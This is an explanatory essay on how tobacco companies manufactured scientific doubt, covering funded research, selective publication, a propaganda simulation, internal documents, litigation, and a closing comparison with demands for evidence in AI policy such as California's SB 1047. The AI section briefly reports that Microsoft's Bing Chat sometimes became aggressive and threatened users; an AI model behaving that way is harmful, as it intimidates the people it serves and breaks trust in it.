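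The Tobacco Institute handled politics and publicity, so it had little need to run experiments if it could bring a convenient study to legislators' attention. In 1983 and 1986, the International Advertising Association published reports, edited by J. J. Boddewyn, a marketing professor, which concluded that bans on tobacco advertising had not significantly reduced smoking. Davis (2008), in *British American Tobacco ghost-wrote reports on tobacco advertising bans*, found that the company had written them. The Tobacco Institute helped arrange for Boddewyn to present the findings to Congress and the media, where they sounded like the work of an independent academic.

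By the late 1970s, the tobacco industry also faced concern about secondhand smoke. It could argue that smokers had chosen their risk, but not that the people around them had. In 1978 the Roper Organization, a polling firm, advised the Tobacco Institute that the long-run "antidote" was to develop and publicise credible medical evidence that other people's smoke was harmless. In 1988, at an industry meeting in London, Philip Morris proposed national teams of scientists and American lawyers "to keep the controversy alive".

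In 1988, Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard also set up the Center for Indoor Air Research. It approved projects in two ways, and used independent review mostly for topics where the companies had less at stake. According to Bero's figures for 1989 to 1993, outside scientists reviewed projects worth $11.2 million, and 70% of these projects dealt with indoor pollutants other than tobacco smoke. A board of tobacco executives approved another $4 million in projects. Almost two-thirds of the executives' projects concerned tobacco smoke, though most measured how much of it people breathed in, not its effects on their health.

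Six researchers funded by the center testified at government hearings, and all of their statements supported the industry's position. Other witnesses cited one study to argue that good ventilation made smoking bans unnecessary, but a congressional subcommittee found that someone had altered and fabricated the study's data. The companies later agreed to close the center in their settlement with the states, but in 2000 Philip Morris started a programme with a similar structure and three of the same advisers.

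### Suppression, selective publication, distraction and selection

Tobacco companies kept some unwelcome results from the public. In 1970 Philip Morris bought a German laboratory, INBIFO, and hired Ragnar Rylander, a Swedish professor, to coordinate its work. Rylander passed the findings to executives in the United States, who decided what to release. Studies at INBIFO indicated that sidestream smoke, which drifts off the burning end of a cigarette and reaches people nearby, is more toxic than the smoke a smoker inhales. Philip Morris did not publish this finding. In 1986 J. K. Wells, a lawyer at Brown & Williamson, suggested the even safer course of not producing such results at all. Wells advised that British American Tobacco should "cease producing information" in other countries that could help people suing the company.

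In selective publication, a company releases only the evidence that helps it. In 1981 Takeshi Hirayama published a study linking secondhand smoke with lung cancer in the non-smoking wives of Japanese smokers. Industry representatives replied that some of the wives had probably smoked without admitting it. Because smokers tend to marry smokers, the wives' own smoking might explain the link. This was a fair point, and Peto and Doll (1986) agreed in *Passive smoking* that such errors might exaggerate the risk. Tobacco companies paid for a Japanese study to support this argument, and the American law firm Covington & Burling managed it. Peter Lee, an industry consultant, published the results in 1995 as sole author. He acknowledged the tobacco money but not the lawyers' role. Eiji Yano, one of the original investigators, had kept the data. He reported that Lee had left out figures that did not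 support the argument, and that the full data led to a different conclusion.

Distraction research is sound research on other causes of a harm, funded to draw attention away from the product. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) gives the example of Wilhelm Hueper, a National Cancer Institute researcher whom the tobacco committee supported. Hueper had established convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. This important work probably saved lives, but it also let the companies point to another cause of the disease. A less impressive example is INBIFO, which published a study suggesting a link between lung cancer and green tea while leaving its findings on sidestream smoke unpublished.

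Such research can mislead a reasonable person. Someone who knows only that lung cancer is increasing, and then learns that asbestos causes it, should attribute somewhat less of the increase to cigarettes. But by Cornfield's reasoning, asbestos could explain the ninefold difference between smokers and non-smokers only if smokers were at least nine times as likely to have been exposed to it. The companies could leave out that step, and most readers would not have known it was missing.

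Industrial selection means funding scientists whose honest methods already tend to give the results the funder wants. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes a company that picks researchers with favourable perspectives and practices from a diverse pool and "otherwise leaves them to their own devices". The special projects came close to this. If lawyers looking for expert witnesses could find a doctor who sincerely doubted that smoking caused cancer and needed a grant, they had no reason to bribe one who believed it did.

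### The funding effect in reviews of passive smoking

The funding effect is the tendency of studies to reach conclusions that suit their funders. Deborah Barnes and Bero measured it in *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998), using 106 reviews of the research on secondhand smoke. The reviewers therefore had broadly similar literature to work from.

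| Authors of the review | Concluded that passive smoking is not harmful | Concluded that it is harmful or did not decide | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With tobacco industry affiliations | 29 | 2 | 31 |
| Without them | 10 | 65 | 75 |
| All | 39 | 67 | 106 |

Overall, 37% of the reviews found no harm. The share was 94% among authors with industry affiliations and 13% among the rest. After Barnes and Bero adjusted for each review's quality, peer-review status, topic and year, the odds of finding no harm were still 88.4 times as high for affiliated authors (95% confidence interval 16.4 to 476.5). The interval is wide because only two affiliated authors reached a different conclusion. Bero later described the result as "about 90 times more likely", which is easy to misread because an odds ratio exaggerates the difference between shares this large. Based on the shares above, affiliated authors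 were about seven times as likely to find no harm.

Barnes and Bero had also expected reviews that found no harm to be of poorer quality, but they found no such link. Their estimate for quality was very imprecise, with an interval from below 0.1 to 67.5, so quality may have mattered more than they could detect. The link with affiliation is hard to attribute to chance, but it doesn't show why the two are linked. The companies might have changed the authors' minds, or they might have hired people who already agreed with them, and this industrial selection could produce all the results in the table on its own.

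Some industry-paid authors could publish their work in symposia. Bero and colleagues compared 297 articles from eleven symposia on passive smoking with 100 articles from scientific journals. None of the symposia had used peer review, and the industry or its affiliates had sponsored six of them. Among the symposium articles, 46% agreed with the industry that tobacco smoke was not harmful, compared with 20% of the journal articles. Funding sources were disclosed in 22% of the symposium articles and 60% of the journal articles. Tobacco companies could then cite the symposium articles to regulators, who might mistake them for ordinary journal articles.

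### The 16 Cities Study

In 1994 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency, proposed extensive restrictions on smoking in workplaces. It had little data on how much smoke people breathed at work, so it assumed they breathed about as much there as at home. The industry had started preparing its response three years earlier, when the Tobacco Institute made a plan to get data showing that exposure in a typical workplace was too low to matter.

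The Center for Indoor Air Research approved $1.2 million for a study of non-smokers' exposure to tobacco smoke and later added $440,000. In the study, 1,564 non-smokers in sixteen cities wore one air pump at work and another for the rest of the day. Roger Jenkins, a chemist at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, presented the results to OSHA and published them with colleagues in 1996. They reported that homes with smoking exposed people to two to four times as much smoke as workplaces with smoking. Scientists at R.J. Reynolds had designed the study, run the fieldwork and analysed the samples. The paper thanked them for their contributions to laboratory and field operations but did not list them as authors.

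In *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study*, Barnes, Hammond and Glantz (2006) accepted the measurements but reached the opposite conclusion. They found two main faults in how Jenkins and colleagues had presented the data.

The original study counted an office as a "smoking workplace" even if people could smoke only in designated areas, or if nobody had smoked near the subject all day. Only 10% of the subjects worked where smoking was unrestricted. Another 12% worked where it was restricted, and fewer than a third of these saw anyone smoke. Median nicotine was 0.575 micrograms per cubic metre in the unrestricted workplaces and 0.088 in the restricted ones. Averaging the two groups made exposure to smoke at work look much lower than it was. The subjects had also recorded in diaries how many cigarettes people smoked near them, but Jenkins left these figures out of the submission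 to OSHA. Jenkins told the hearing that such reports were of doubtful value, but used them in a paper four years later.

Jenkins and colleagues also made the wrong comparison for a regulator. They asked whether people got more smoke at home or at work, but OSHA needed to know how much a person's total exposure would fall if nobody smoked at work. Barnes and colleagues compared people with similar smoke exposure at home but different exposure at work. Working around smoke doubled total daily exposure for people who lived with smokers and raised it more than tenfold for those with smoke-free homes. People spend about sixteen hours a day away from work, so home could easily be the larger source, but a workplace ban would still have protected them.

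In 1997 Judge Robert Kaye refused to let Jenkins testify about the study in a flight attendants' lawsuit, because the extent of R.J. Reynolds' involvement cast doubt on its reliability. Jenkins later disputed the critics' account of the disclosures. Barnes, Glantz and Hammond (2007) replied in *Environmental Tobacco Smoke* that they had not accused Jenkins of hiding who funded the research. They had complained that readers could not tell how far the company had planned and controlled it. OSHA withdrew its proposal in 2001, but the dates alone do not show that the study was the reason.

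### A model of propaganda with honest results

A propagandist does not need to pay for any research. Weatherall and colleagues, three philosophers of science, tested this with a computer simulation. Simulated scientists choose between two actions, which could represent two medical treatments. Everyone knows that action A succeeds half the time. Action B succeeds slightly more often, but the scientists know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse than A.

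Each scientist starts with a random degree of belief that B is better. In every round, those who favour B try it a fixed number of times, while those who favour A produce no new evidence about B. Each scientist sees their own results and those of their contacts, then updates their belief using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. A run ends when every scientist prefers A or every scientist is more than 99% sure that B is better.

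The policymakers run no experiments. They start out sceptical of B, hear from some of the scientists and update their beliefs by the same rule the scientists use. The propagandist sees every result and passes on to the policymakers only those in which B happened to do badly. Nobody invents or alters any data. In many of the runs where the scientists correctly settled on B, the policymakers still became nearly certain that A was better.

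Suppose that B succeeds 60% of the time, and a scientist tries it 10 times. The study points the wrong way if it has fewer than five successes. The chance of exactly i successes is C(10, i) × 0.6^i × 0.4^(10−i), where C(10, i) is the number of ways of choosing which i trials succeed. Adding the chances for zero to four successes gives:

0.0001 + 0.0016 + 0.0106 + 0.0425 + 0.1115 ≈ 0.166

So about 17% of such studies will favour the worse action by luck. With 100 trials, the chance of fewer than 50 successes is under 2%. The next table shows the same 1,000 trials divided into studies of different sizes.

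| Trials in each study | Number of studies | Chance that a study points the wrong way | Misleading studies to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 40% | 400 |
| 10 | 100 | 17% | 17 |
| 20 | 50 | 13% | 6 |
| 50 | 20 | 6% | 1 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.7% | 0.2 |

The total evidence is the same in every row. Someone who saw all of it would find about 600 successes and have no doubt that B was better. But the propagandist has about 17 genuine studies to publicize if the scientists ran 10 trials per study, and probably none if they ran 100.

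If 100 scientists each ran 10 trials of B, a policymaker would need to hear directly from about 24 of them just to cancel out the propagandist. This assumes that B's true success rate must be either 60% or 40%, so each success multiplies the odds in favour of B by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. An average study has six successes and four failures, so it multiplies the odds by 1.5², or 2.25. The misleading studies average 3.6 successes, and each divides the odds by about 3.1. If ten scientists had run 100 trials each, hearing from one would usually be enough.

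The simulations followed the same pattern. Policymakers did better when they listened to more scientists, when B's advantage was larger and when each study was bigger. Adding scientists often made policymakers do worse if they still heard from only a few, because a larger field produced more stray results for the propagandist to collect. Policymakers also counted a study twice if they heard about it from both a scientist and the propagandist. Removing this double counting weakened the propagandist but didn't change the general pattern.

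Weatherall and colleagues also simulated a propagandist who ran experiments and published only the results that supported its case. The propagandist did best by splitting a fixed budget into the smallest possible studies. In another version, a journalist replaced the propagandist and tried to be fair by reporting one result on each side in every round. The policymakers still moved towards the truth, but more slowly. From 1949 to 1987, American broadcasters were subject to a roughly similar rule, the Fairness Doctrine.

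The British tobacco industry did something very like selective sharing in 1986. Lee and two colleagues had estimated that non-smokers married to smokers had a relative risk of lung cancer of about 1.1. They had data on only 47 married non-smokers with the disease, and with confidence limits of 0.5 to 2.4, the result was compatible with either no increase in risk or a doubling. *The Times* reported it under a headline announcing no significant danger. Peto and Doll describe how, three days later, the industry's Tobacco Advisory Council sent the article to every member of Parliament. The council had paid for the study under an agreement with adequate safeguards for scientific impartiality, but these did not cover how the industry used the results.

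The model, in which a propagandist can only pass on contrary results, fits secondhand smoke better than smoking itself. The relative risk from living with a smoker was probably between 1.2 and 1.5, so small studies would often miss it. Bero reports that about 20% of published peer-reviewed articles on passive smoking had statistically non-significant findings. The link between smoking and lung cancer was so strong that it had appeared in every study the Surgeon General's committee considered. A propagandist would have had almost no contrary results to pass on for smoking itself, so the companies had to rely more on demanding a different kind of proof and pointing to other possible causes.

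Larger studies are the obvious defence, and scientists could pool small ones before publishing. Weatherall and colleagues suggest that funders support a few large studies rather than many small ones, and that universities stop rewarding scientists for the number of papers they publish. Readers can get some of the same protection by asking for a review of all the evidence, although Barnes and Bero's sample shows that a review's conclusions can depend on who wrote it.

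### How selection can change a whole field

Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner modelled industrial selection in 2017, and Weatherall and colleagues summarise the idea. Scientists in a field use different methods, often for good reasons, and some methods favour a company's product more than others. The company funds scientists who already use those methods. The money lets them publish more, run larger studies and train more students, who tend to use the same methods. The field's conclusions shift even though no individual scientist has changed position.

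Holman and Bruner give the example of a class of heart drugs. Some researchers tested whether the drugs reduced irregular heartbeats, assuming that this would prevent deaths, and found that they did so very well. Later studies counted deaths directly and found that the drugs substantially increased them. Companies had funded the research on heartbeats but not the research on deaths. The scientists who measured heartbeats were using a reasonable shortcut and had no need to hide anything.

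Company grants could quickly change which method most laboratories in a field use. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that half the laboratories measure heartbeats and half count deaths, and that the grants allow the first group to train twice as many successors as the second. If every student keeps the teacher's method, the ratio goes from 1:1 to 2:1 after one generation, 4:1 after two and 8:1 after three. Eight laboratories in nine would then use the method that the company prefers, and a propagandist who shares results selectively would have far more results from that method to choose from.

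Rules against fraud or interference would not stop a company from shaping a field by choosing which researchers to support, and a scientist in that field could truthfully deny having been influenced. The American Cancer Society attacked epidemiologist James Enstrom's 2003 paper on passive smoking as a tobacco industry study. In *Defending legitimate epidemiologic research*, Enstrom writes that the industry had no part in conducting, writing or publishing it. Even if that is entirely correct, it addresses only interference, and not why a company chose to support one researcher over another, which the researcher may not know.

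### What a simulation leaves out

Weatherall and colleagues concede that modelling alone cannot establish that propaganda delayed action on smoking. They built the model partly because the effect of propaganda is hard to separate from other causes in the historical record. Smoking was an ingrained habit, including among doctors and legislators, and the industry made large political contributions, so regulation might have come slowly even if nobody had spread doubt. In a simulation, unlike in history, the researchers can remove the propagandist and run everything again.

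They argue that the model shows more than what could have happened, because documents confirm that the companies used similar methods. That argument is reasonable but limited. The simulated policymakers trust every result they see and never suspect that someone is selecting them, whereas real legislators knew that the Tobacco Institute was a lobby. Some legislators also represented tobacco-growing states and might have voted the same way even with perfect knowledge of the science. To say how many years the campaign delayed the decline in smoking, a historian would have to estimate how fast smoking would have declined without it. The model can't provide that estimate because it doesn't include cigarettes, taxes or elections.

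## What the internal documents showed, and what the delay cost

For decades, outsiders could mostly only guess what cigarette company staff believed about smoking, until millions of pages of internal documents became public in the 1990s. These documents contain good evidence that senior staff knew more than the companies admitted, although the most famous one is weaker evidence of this than its reputation suggests.

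### What scientists and lawyers wrote in private

In 1961 Helmut Wakeham, who ran research at Philip Morris, drew up a "partial list" of 40 carcinogens in cigarette smoke. That year Liggett's scientific consultants, Arthur D. Little, told the company that cigarette tobacco contained materials that were "cancer causing", "cancer promoting" and "poisonous". The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported both documents and a reply on the industry's behalf that the scientists had only meant substances known to cause cancer in animals. That is a fair point about the list, since a compound that gives mice tumours may do nothing at the dose a smoker gets. But a company that knew of 40 suspected carcinogens in smoke could not honestly suggest that the case against cigarettes was only statistical.

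Alan Rodgman, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed the evidence on smoking and health in 1962. According to SourceWatch's *1962 Analysis of the Smoking and Health Problem*, the review shows that the companies' joint research committee had itself produced studies that isolated carcinogens in smoke and found that smoke caused tumours and paralysed the tiny hairs that clear the airways. Rodgman seems to have wanted Reynolds to learn more about its own products in case the government tried to regulate them.

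Kessler found that the companies privately recognised the growing evidence before 1964, and that their joint campaign in the 1950s denied a link they acknowledged in their own documents. The early papers still leave some room for sincere doubt, because the companies could have recognised that the evidence was growing without accepting what it pointed to.

Addison Yeaman, general counsel of Brown & Williamson, wrote a memo on 17 July 1963, six months before the Surgeon General's report. Frontline's *Addison Yeaman Memo* reproduces long extracts. Yeaman wrote that "nicotine is addictive" and that the company was therefore in the business of selling an addictive drug. He stopped short of admitting that cigarettes cause lung cancer, although Frontline's commentary says he did. He introduced his list of diseases as what "we will assume the Surgeon General's committee to say", and then wrote, "We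 challenge those charges". But elsewhere he put the odds "greatly against" proving that smoke played no part in cancer, so he evidently expected the charge to turn out true.

Yeaman advised the industry to stop repeating "not proven", to pay for massive research into removing whatever caused cancer, and to print a warning on the packet voluntarily. He thought the warning would help in court, because warned smokers would have accepted the risk. The companies did not take this advice at the time. In 1978 a Philip Morris executive took the opposite legal view, writing that to concede any harm would be "tantamount to an admission of guilt". Yeaman's memo shows that denial was a choice, since a senior officer had proposed an alternative on commercial and legal grounds.

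### "Doubt is our product"

By the late 1960s cigarette distributors were complaining about falling sales in parts of the country. *Smoking and health a potpourri of industry thought* (2025), an archived industry paper from those years, quotes one as saying, "People are believing the wild statistical claims". In 1969 someone in the industry responded to the same problem with a nine-page marketing proposal. Critics have quoted its line "Doubt is our product" ever since. The proposal called doubt the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind, and a means of "establishing a controversy".

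The proposal came from Brown & Williamson, though some accounts attribute it to R.J. Reynolds. The archive record in SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* places it in the company's files, on pages with numbers ending in 0951 to 0959. The next page, 0960, begins a memo in which John Burgard, an executive vice president at the company, ordered the project. The company then developed and tested the advertisements for Kool, one of its own brands. SourceWatch guesses that Robert Pittman, a marketing supervisor at Brown & Williamson, wrote the proposal.

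The proposal containing this line is strong evidence that the company set out to create doubt, but poor evidence that its marketing staff privately accepted that smoking was harmful. Papers filed with it say the project's first objective was to remove from millions of minds "the false conviction that cigarette smoking causes lung cancer". Whoever wrote this either believed that the science was wrong or was keeping up the pretence among colleagues. Yeaman's memo, written at the same company six years earlier, is much better evidence of private acceptance, though it is less widely quoted.

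### Operation Berkshire

In 1976 Tony Garrett, chairman of Britain's Imperial Tobacco, invited the other large international companies to agree on a common defence, under the code name Operation Berkshire. Seven chief executives met secretly at Shockerwick House, an English country house, in June 1977. They feared that governments would pick off countries or companies "one by one". To prevent this they created the International Committee on Smoking Issues (ICOSI).

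*Tobacco industry issues management organizations* (McDaniel, Intinarelli and Malone, 2008) reconstructed ICOSI's work from about 1,000 internal documents. ICOSI's members endorsed the position that a "controversy" existed and that only further research could establish whether smoking caused disease. They agreed to "hold the line" on what they would admit to their governments and to resist any warning label implying that smoking caused disease. They also agreed to avoid health claims in advertising, much as the American companies had done at the Plaza Hotel.

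A company that sincerely rejected the charge might also have wanted to avoid statements that could lose it a lawsuit, so the agreement does not prove that its members knew the truth. ICOSI's response to unwelcome advice is harder to excuse. Its own medical research group criticised several position papers as biased and inaccurate, and called the plan to pursue only favourable research "unethical" and "downright stupid". The board disbanded the group in September 1979.

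ICOSI also hired a British firm, METRA, to study twenty years of industry data. METRA found no significant relationship between advertising and sales, which helped the case against an advertising ban. But it also found that people smoked less when prices rose, and it refused to drop that finding. ICOSI decided to withhold these results from the European Commission because some governments might respond by raising prices. ICOSI's Middle East group wrote a press article urging health ministers to do research "into such areas as might occupy their time for a considerable period". The purpose of delay is rarely stated so plainly in the documents. By 1984 ICOSI's successor, INFOTAB, had 69 members operating in 57 countries.

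### The executives before Congress

On 14 April 1994, the chief executives of seven American tobacco companies told a congressional subcommittee under oath that they believed nicotine was not addictive. Their answer mattered because the Food and Drug Administration was considering whether it could regulate cigarettes. As Knowledge at Wharton explains, the law defined a drug partly by whether its maker intended it to affect the body. An executive who admitted selling cigarettes because nicotine was addictive would have given the agency the evidence it needed.

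The agency's staff found an early-1970s memo in which a Reynolds executive described nicotine as "a habit-forming alkaloid". Employees at Brown & Williamson and its parent, British American Tobacco, researched and discussed the drug's effects from 1962 to 1984, according to *Nicotine and addiction* (1995).

| Subject | In private | In public |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 1962: Rodgman reviews the research committee's own evidence of harm. | 1964 onwards: the companies continue to call the link unproven. |
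| Nicotine, Brown & Williamson | 1963: Yeaman writes that it is addictive. | 1994: the chief executive testifies to believing that it is not. |
| Nicotine, R.J. Reynolds | Early 1970s: an executive calls it habit-forming. | 1994: the chief executive testifies to the same belief. |
| Research | By 1979: ICOSI's medical group objects to selecting favourable research. | ICOSI's members maintain that more research is needed. |

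The 1994 testimony of Brown & Williamson's chief executive is difficult to attribute to ignorance, even if he never read Yeaman's memo, because the company and its parent had researched nicotine for two decades. Still, testimony about beliefs is hard to prove false.

### How the record became public

Merrell Williams, who worked for a law firm used by Brown & Williamson, stole thousands of pages from its files. Mike Moore, the attorney general of Mississippi, and Dick Scruggs, a lawyer, passed the papers to Congress. Someone calling himself "Mr. Butts" also sent a set to Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco. In July 1995 the Journal of the American Medical Association published a series of articles on the papers, introduced by *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995). Jeffrey Wigand, once Brown & Williamson's head of research, testified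 against the company in Mississippi's lawsuit later that year.

Far more came out through lawsuits. In the forty years to 1994, smokers and their families brought more than 800 claims, won only two and lost both on appeal. Juries tended to hold smokers responsible for their own habit, and each plaintiff also had to show that cigarettes had caused a particular illness. Moore avoided both obstacles in May 1994, when Mississippi sued to recover what it had spent on treating smokers through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. The companies could not say that the state had accepted the risk of smoking. The state also did not need to identify which lung cancers were due to cigarettes, because it could estimate its losses from the overall share of cases that smoking caused.

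More than forty states eventually sued. In June 1997 their attorneys general and the companies proposed a national deal worth about $368.5 billion over 25 years, which would have shielded the companies from class actions. The deal required legislation, which Congress rejected in 1998. Four states settled separately for a total of more than $35 billion. One of them, Minnesota, had obtained a court order for a depository of company documents.

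On 23 November 1998 the four largest manufacturers and the other 46 states signed the Master Settlement Agreement. The companies agreed to pay at least $206 billion over the first 25 years and to keep paying after that. They accepted limits on marketing, including a ban on billboards, and agreed to dissolve the Council for Tobacco Research, the Tobacco Institute and the Center for Indoor Air Research. They also had to make public the documents they had handed over in the states' lawsuits. *Master Settlement Agreement (MSA) Spending and Tobacco Control Efforts* calls the agreement a much watered-down version of the failed deal, but the release of the documents was probably more useful to historians than anything Congress had discussed.

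The UCSF Industry Documents Library now holds 14 million tobacco documents. Anyone could make a damning collection from the worst ten, much as a propagandist picks stray results from a large field of honest studies. Researchers can guard against this by following one subject through many files, as McDaniel and colleagues did, and the companies could answer in court with documents of their own.

The archive also has gaps that favour the companies, which still withhold some papers as privileged or confidential. In 2004 Judge Kessler found that eleven senior people at Philip Morris had violated an order to preserve documents. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v Philip Morris* records that she fined the company $250,000 for each of them and barred all eleven from testifying at the trial.

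### The racketeering judgment

The federal government had sued the companies under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), a law best known for its use against organised crime. The government had to prove that the companies ran a joint enterprise through a pattern of crimes, in this case mail and wire fraud. In their *Corrected Post-Trial Brief of Joint Defendants* (2005), Philip Morris and the other defendants argued that the government had failed to meet RICO's requirements.

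Kessler rejected this in August 2006. She found a scheme to defraud in "most, but not all" of the areas the government had alleged. California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies* quotes her as writing that the companies had "lied, misrepresented, and deceived the American public" for fifty years. They had suppressed research, destroyed documents, manipulated nicotine to sustain addiction, and misled smokers about low-tar and light cigarettes to discourage them from quitting.

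The penalties were mild by comparison. An appeals court had already limited the remedies to preventing future fraud. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* reports that Kessler therefore turned down a proposal from health groups for up to $108 billion in anti-smoking programmes. She forbade the companies to re-create their dissolved research bodies in any form, and ordered them to publish corrective statements. After years of litigation, the statements appeared on company websites and cigarette packs in 2018. They reached shops only in 2023, seventeen years after the judgment, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *U.S. Racketeering Verdict*.

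The judgment does not establish how much harm the fraud did. In a fraud case of this kind, the law punishes the scheme, "not its success", as the D.C. Circuit said on appeal. The government had to show that the false statements concerned something a reasonable person would think important when deciding whether to smoke. It did not have to prove that anyone had believed them or estimate how many people would otherwise have quit.

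### How much delay the campaign caused

Any estimate of the delay depends on its start date. Scientists considered the link proven by 1954, according to *Molecular mechanisms of the preventable causes of cancer in the United States*. Brandt told the court that the medical profession had reached a consensus by the 1950s but acknowledged that "a group of skeptics" existed, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Trial Focuses on History of Smoking-Cancer Link*. Kessler's date was 1964. Choosing 1954 instead of 1964 lengthens the estimated delay by ten years, regardless of the companies' conduct.

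*The historical decline of tobacco smoking among United States physicians* reports that American cigarette consumption fell by 6% in 1954 and then rose again. It peaked in 1963 at about 4,300 cigarettes a year for each adult. Consumption fell as the first alarming studies reached the public and recovered after the Frank Statement, so the timing is consistent with the companies' reassurances having worked. It is equally consistent with a brief scare that would have faded anyway, or with smokers switching to filter cigarettes because they believed these were safer.

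Public belief moved against the companies throughout. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who thought smoking was a cause of lung cancer rose from about four in ten in 1954 to about seven in ten by 1969. Panzer admitted in his 1972 memo, extracted in *Creating Doubt About the Health Charge*, that the industry's position with the public "has deteriorated and will continue to worsen". Today most American adults accept the link with lung cancer, but Mills and Wiesen (2021), in *Beliefs About the Health Effects of Smoking Among Adults*, note that fewer accept the links with other cancers and chronic diseases. Some of that gap may be left over from the campaign, and some may reflect the greater publicity lung cancer has had.

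Lung cancer deaths in the 1950s and early 1960s are a poor measure of the campaign's effects because the disease takes decades to develop. American deaths rose from about 18,000 in 1950 to about 41,000 in 1962, but most of these people had started smoking long before the Plaza Hotel meeting. People who died because the companies reassured them in 1954 or 1964 would mostly appear in the figures for the 1970s and later.

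Many people kept smoking after they had accepted the danger, and for them addiction and habit are more obvious explanations than doubt. But doubt is hard to separate from addiction and habit, because an "open question" is most useful to an addicted smoker looking for a reason not to quit. The companies also denied that smoking was addictive, so young people who started may have expected to be able to stop whenever they liked.

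The companies argued in court that smokers had known the risk all along. Theodore Wilson, a historian at the University of Kansas, gave an affidavit on public awareness for the defence in *Alga Emis, et Al, v. the American Tobacco Company, et al*. If everyone knew, the campaign can have delayed very little. But the companies were themselves calling the danger unproven, which makes it awkward for them to argue that every smoker knew of it. Someone may also have heard that cigarettes are bad for you without knowing that heavy smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer many times over.

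Governments had their own reasons to move slowly. Cigarette taxes brought in revenue, tobacco companies donated to politicians, and tobacco growers voted. The Master Settlement Agreement gave the states a new financial interest in cigarette sales, because the companies' payments shrink as sales fall. The Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society also blames universities, foundations and health organisations, which it accuses of choosing money for endless research over action.

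Britain is a useful comparison because its leading medical body, the Royal College of Physicians, published a report on the dangers of smoking in 1962, two years before the Surgeon General's. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* (Gilmore, Barry and Fabbri, 2025) describes how governments then relied on voluntary agreements with the industry for about thirty years. Under the first, in 1972, packets could carry "health hints" such as advice to leave a long stub. Health warnings became compulsory only in 1991, and covered 6% of the packet. A government could evidently accept the evidence and still do little, but industry-nominated scientists sat on the committee that first advised ministers, so even Britain does not show how quickly a government would have acted without the companies' influence.

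Smoking caused about 443,000 premature deaths a year in the United States in the 2000s, so even a small effect from the campaign would have meant many deaths. Nobody knows what share of the smoking behind those deaths the campaign was responsible for. As an illustration, 1% would mean about 4,400 deaths a year, and 5% would mean about 22,000.

Matthes, Fabbri and colleagues (2023), in *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?*, write that the industry's disinformation led to "significant delays", but give no number of years. That claim is very likely true, and probably as much as anyone can say about the campaign as a whole. Historians can say more about single decisions. They can show that ICOSI kept evidence on prices from the European Commission, and why, but not that the Commission would have acted on it. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and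 Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute* acknowledges the same limit in a later case, where the written record could not establish that the companies' presentations had changed an official report.

Panzer thought the strategy had partly worked. He called it "brilliantly conceived and executed" and said it had helped win "important battles", but described it as only a "holding strategy". He was a publicist assessing his own side's publicity, and he had a reason to stress that the old approach was failing because he wanted approval for a new project. Still, he had little reason to tell the president of the Tobacco Institute that doubt had given the industry more time unless he believed it.

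## The view that demands for more evidence on AI repeat the tobacco strategy

In August 2024 California legislators passed SB 1047, a bill on the dangers of the most expensive AI models. It would have required developers to write safety plans, submit to outside audits and keep the ability to shut a model down. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Opponents argued, among other things, that evidence was lacking. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that there was "little scientific evidence of harm" of the kind the bill was meant to prevent, such as mass casualties. Newsom vetoed the bill in September, arguing that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science".

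Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, compared arguments like these with the cigarette companies' demand for proof. The three computer scientists do not object to evidence. Their complaint is that too high a standard for action makes it harder to gather the evidence that good policy needs. They quote several people who had asked for more of it:

| Who | Evidence they found lacking | What they wanted to hold back |
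|---|---|---|
| Lofgren and other members of Congress | Harm from advanced models, such as mass casualties | SB 1047 |
| Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | An understanding of the risk AI adds to that of existing computer systems | New rules made specially for AI |
| Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers | Evidence that meets "a high evidentiary standard" | "Highly committal" policy |
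| Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, of Princeton University | Past data for estimating the probability of a catastrophe | Action based on speculative estimates |
| Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford University centre | "Massive evidence" of discrimination by AI | Policy against such discrimination |

Casper and colleagues warn against treating the people quoted as a single camp or judging them by quotations out of context. Few of them worked for a company that trained frontier models, and most had no private test results to hide. People who manufacture doubt privately accept that the harm is real, and nothing in the quotations shows that these people did.

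### How a high standard can keep evidence scarce

The argument starts with how people learn about AI risks. In February 2023, users of Microsoft's Bing Chat, an AI assistant for browsing the web, found that it sometimes became aggressive and threatened them. Microsoft fixed the problem but, according to Casper and colleagues, never published a report on its causes. Outside researchers therefore missed the chance to learn which technical and management decisions had led to the behaviour.

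Some harms are also easier to measure than others. A tester can quickly find out whether a model insults a demographic group, but a model that has learned not to may still stereotype groups in subtler ways. Benchmarks, the standardised tests researchers use to compare models, can miss these subtler harms. Casper and colleagues cite Ren and colleagues, who found in 2024 that many benchmarks meant to measure harmlessness mostly reflected a model's general ability. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025), a popular account of the same argument, compares benchmarks with experiments on laboratory mice, which often behave differently from wild mice.

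A new type of failure leaves no direct evidence until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before it exploded in 1986, and those successes helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. Researchers may also overlook problems that their own societies don't have. Most work on AI fairness comes from Western countries and focuses on race and gender, so it can easily miss caste discrimination in India.

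A government that regulates only the harms for which it already has strong evidence will neglect those that nobody has measured well. Without rules that require companies to test and report, it also won't get much better evidence about those harms, and people will still be able to object next year that the evidence is too weak.

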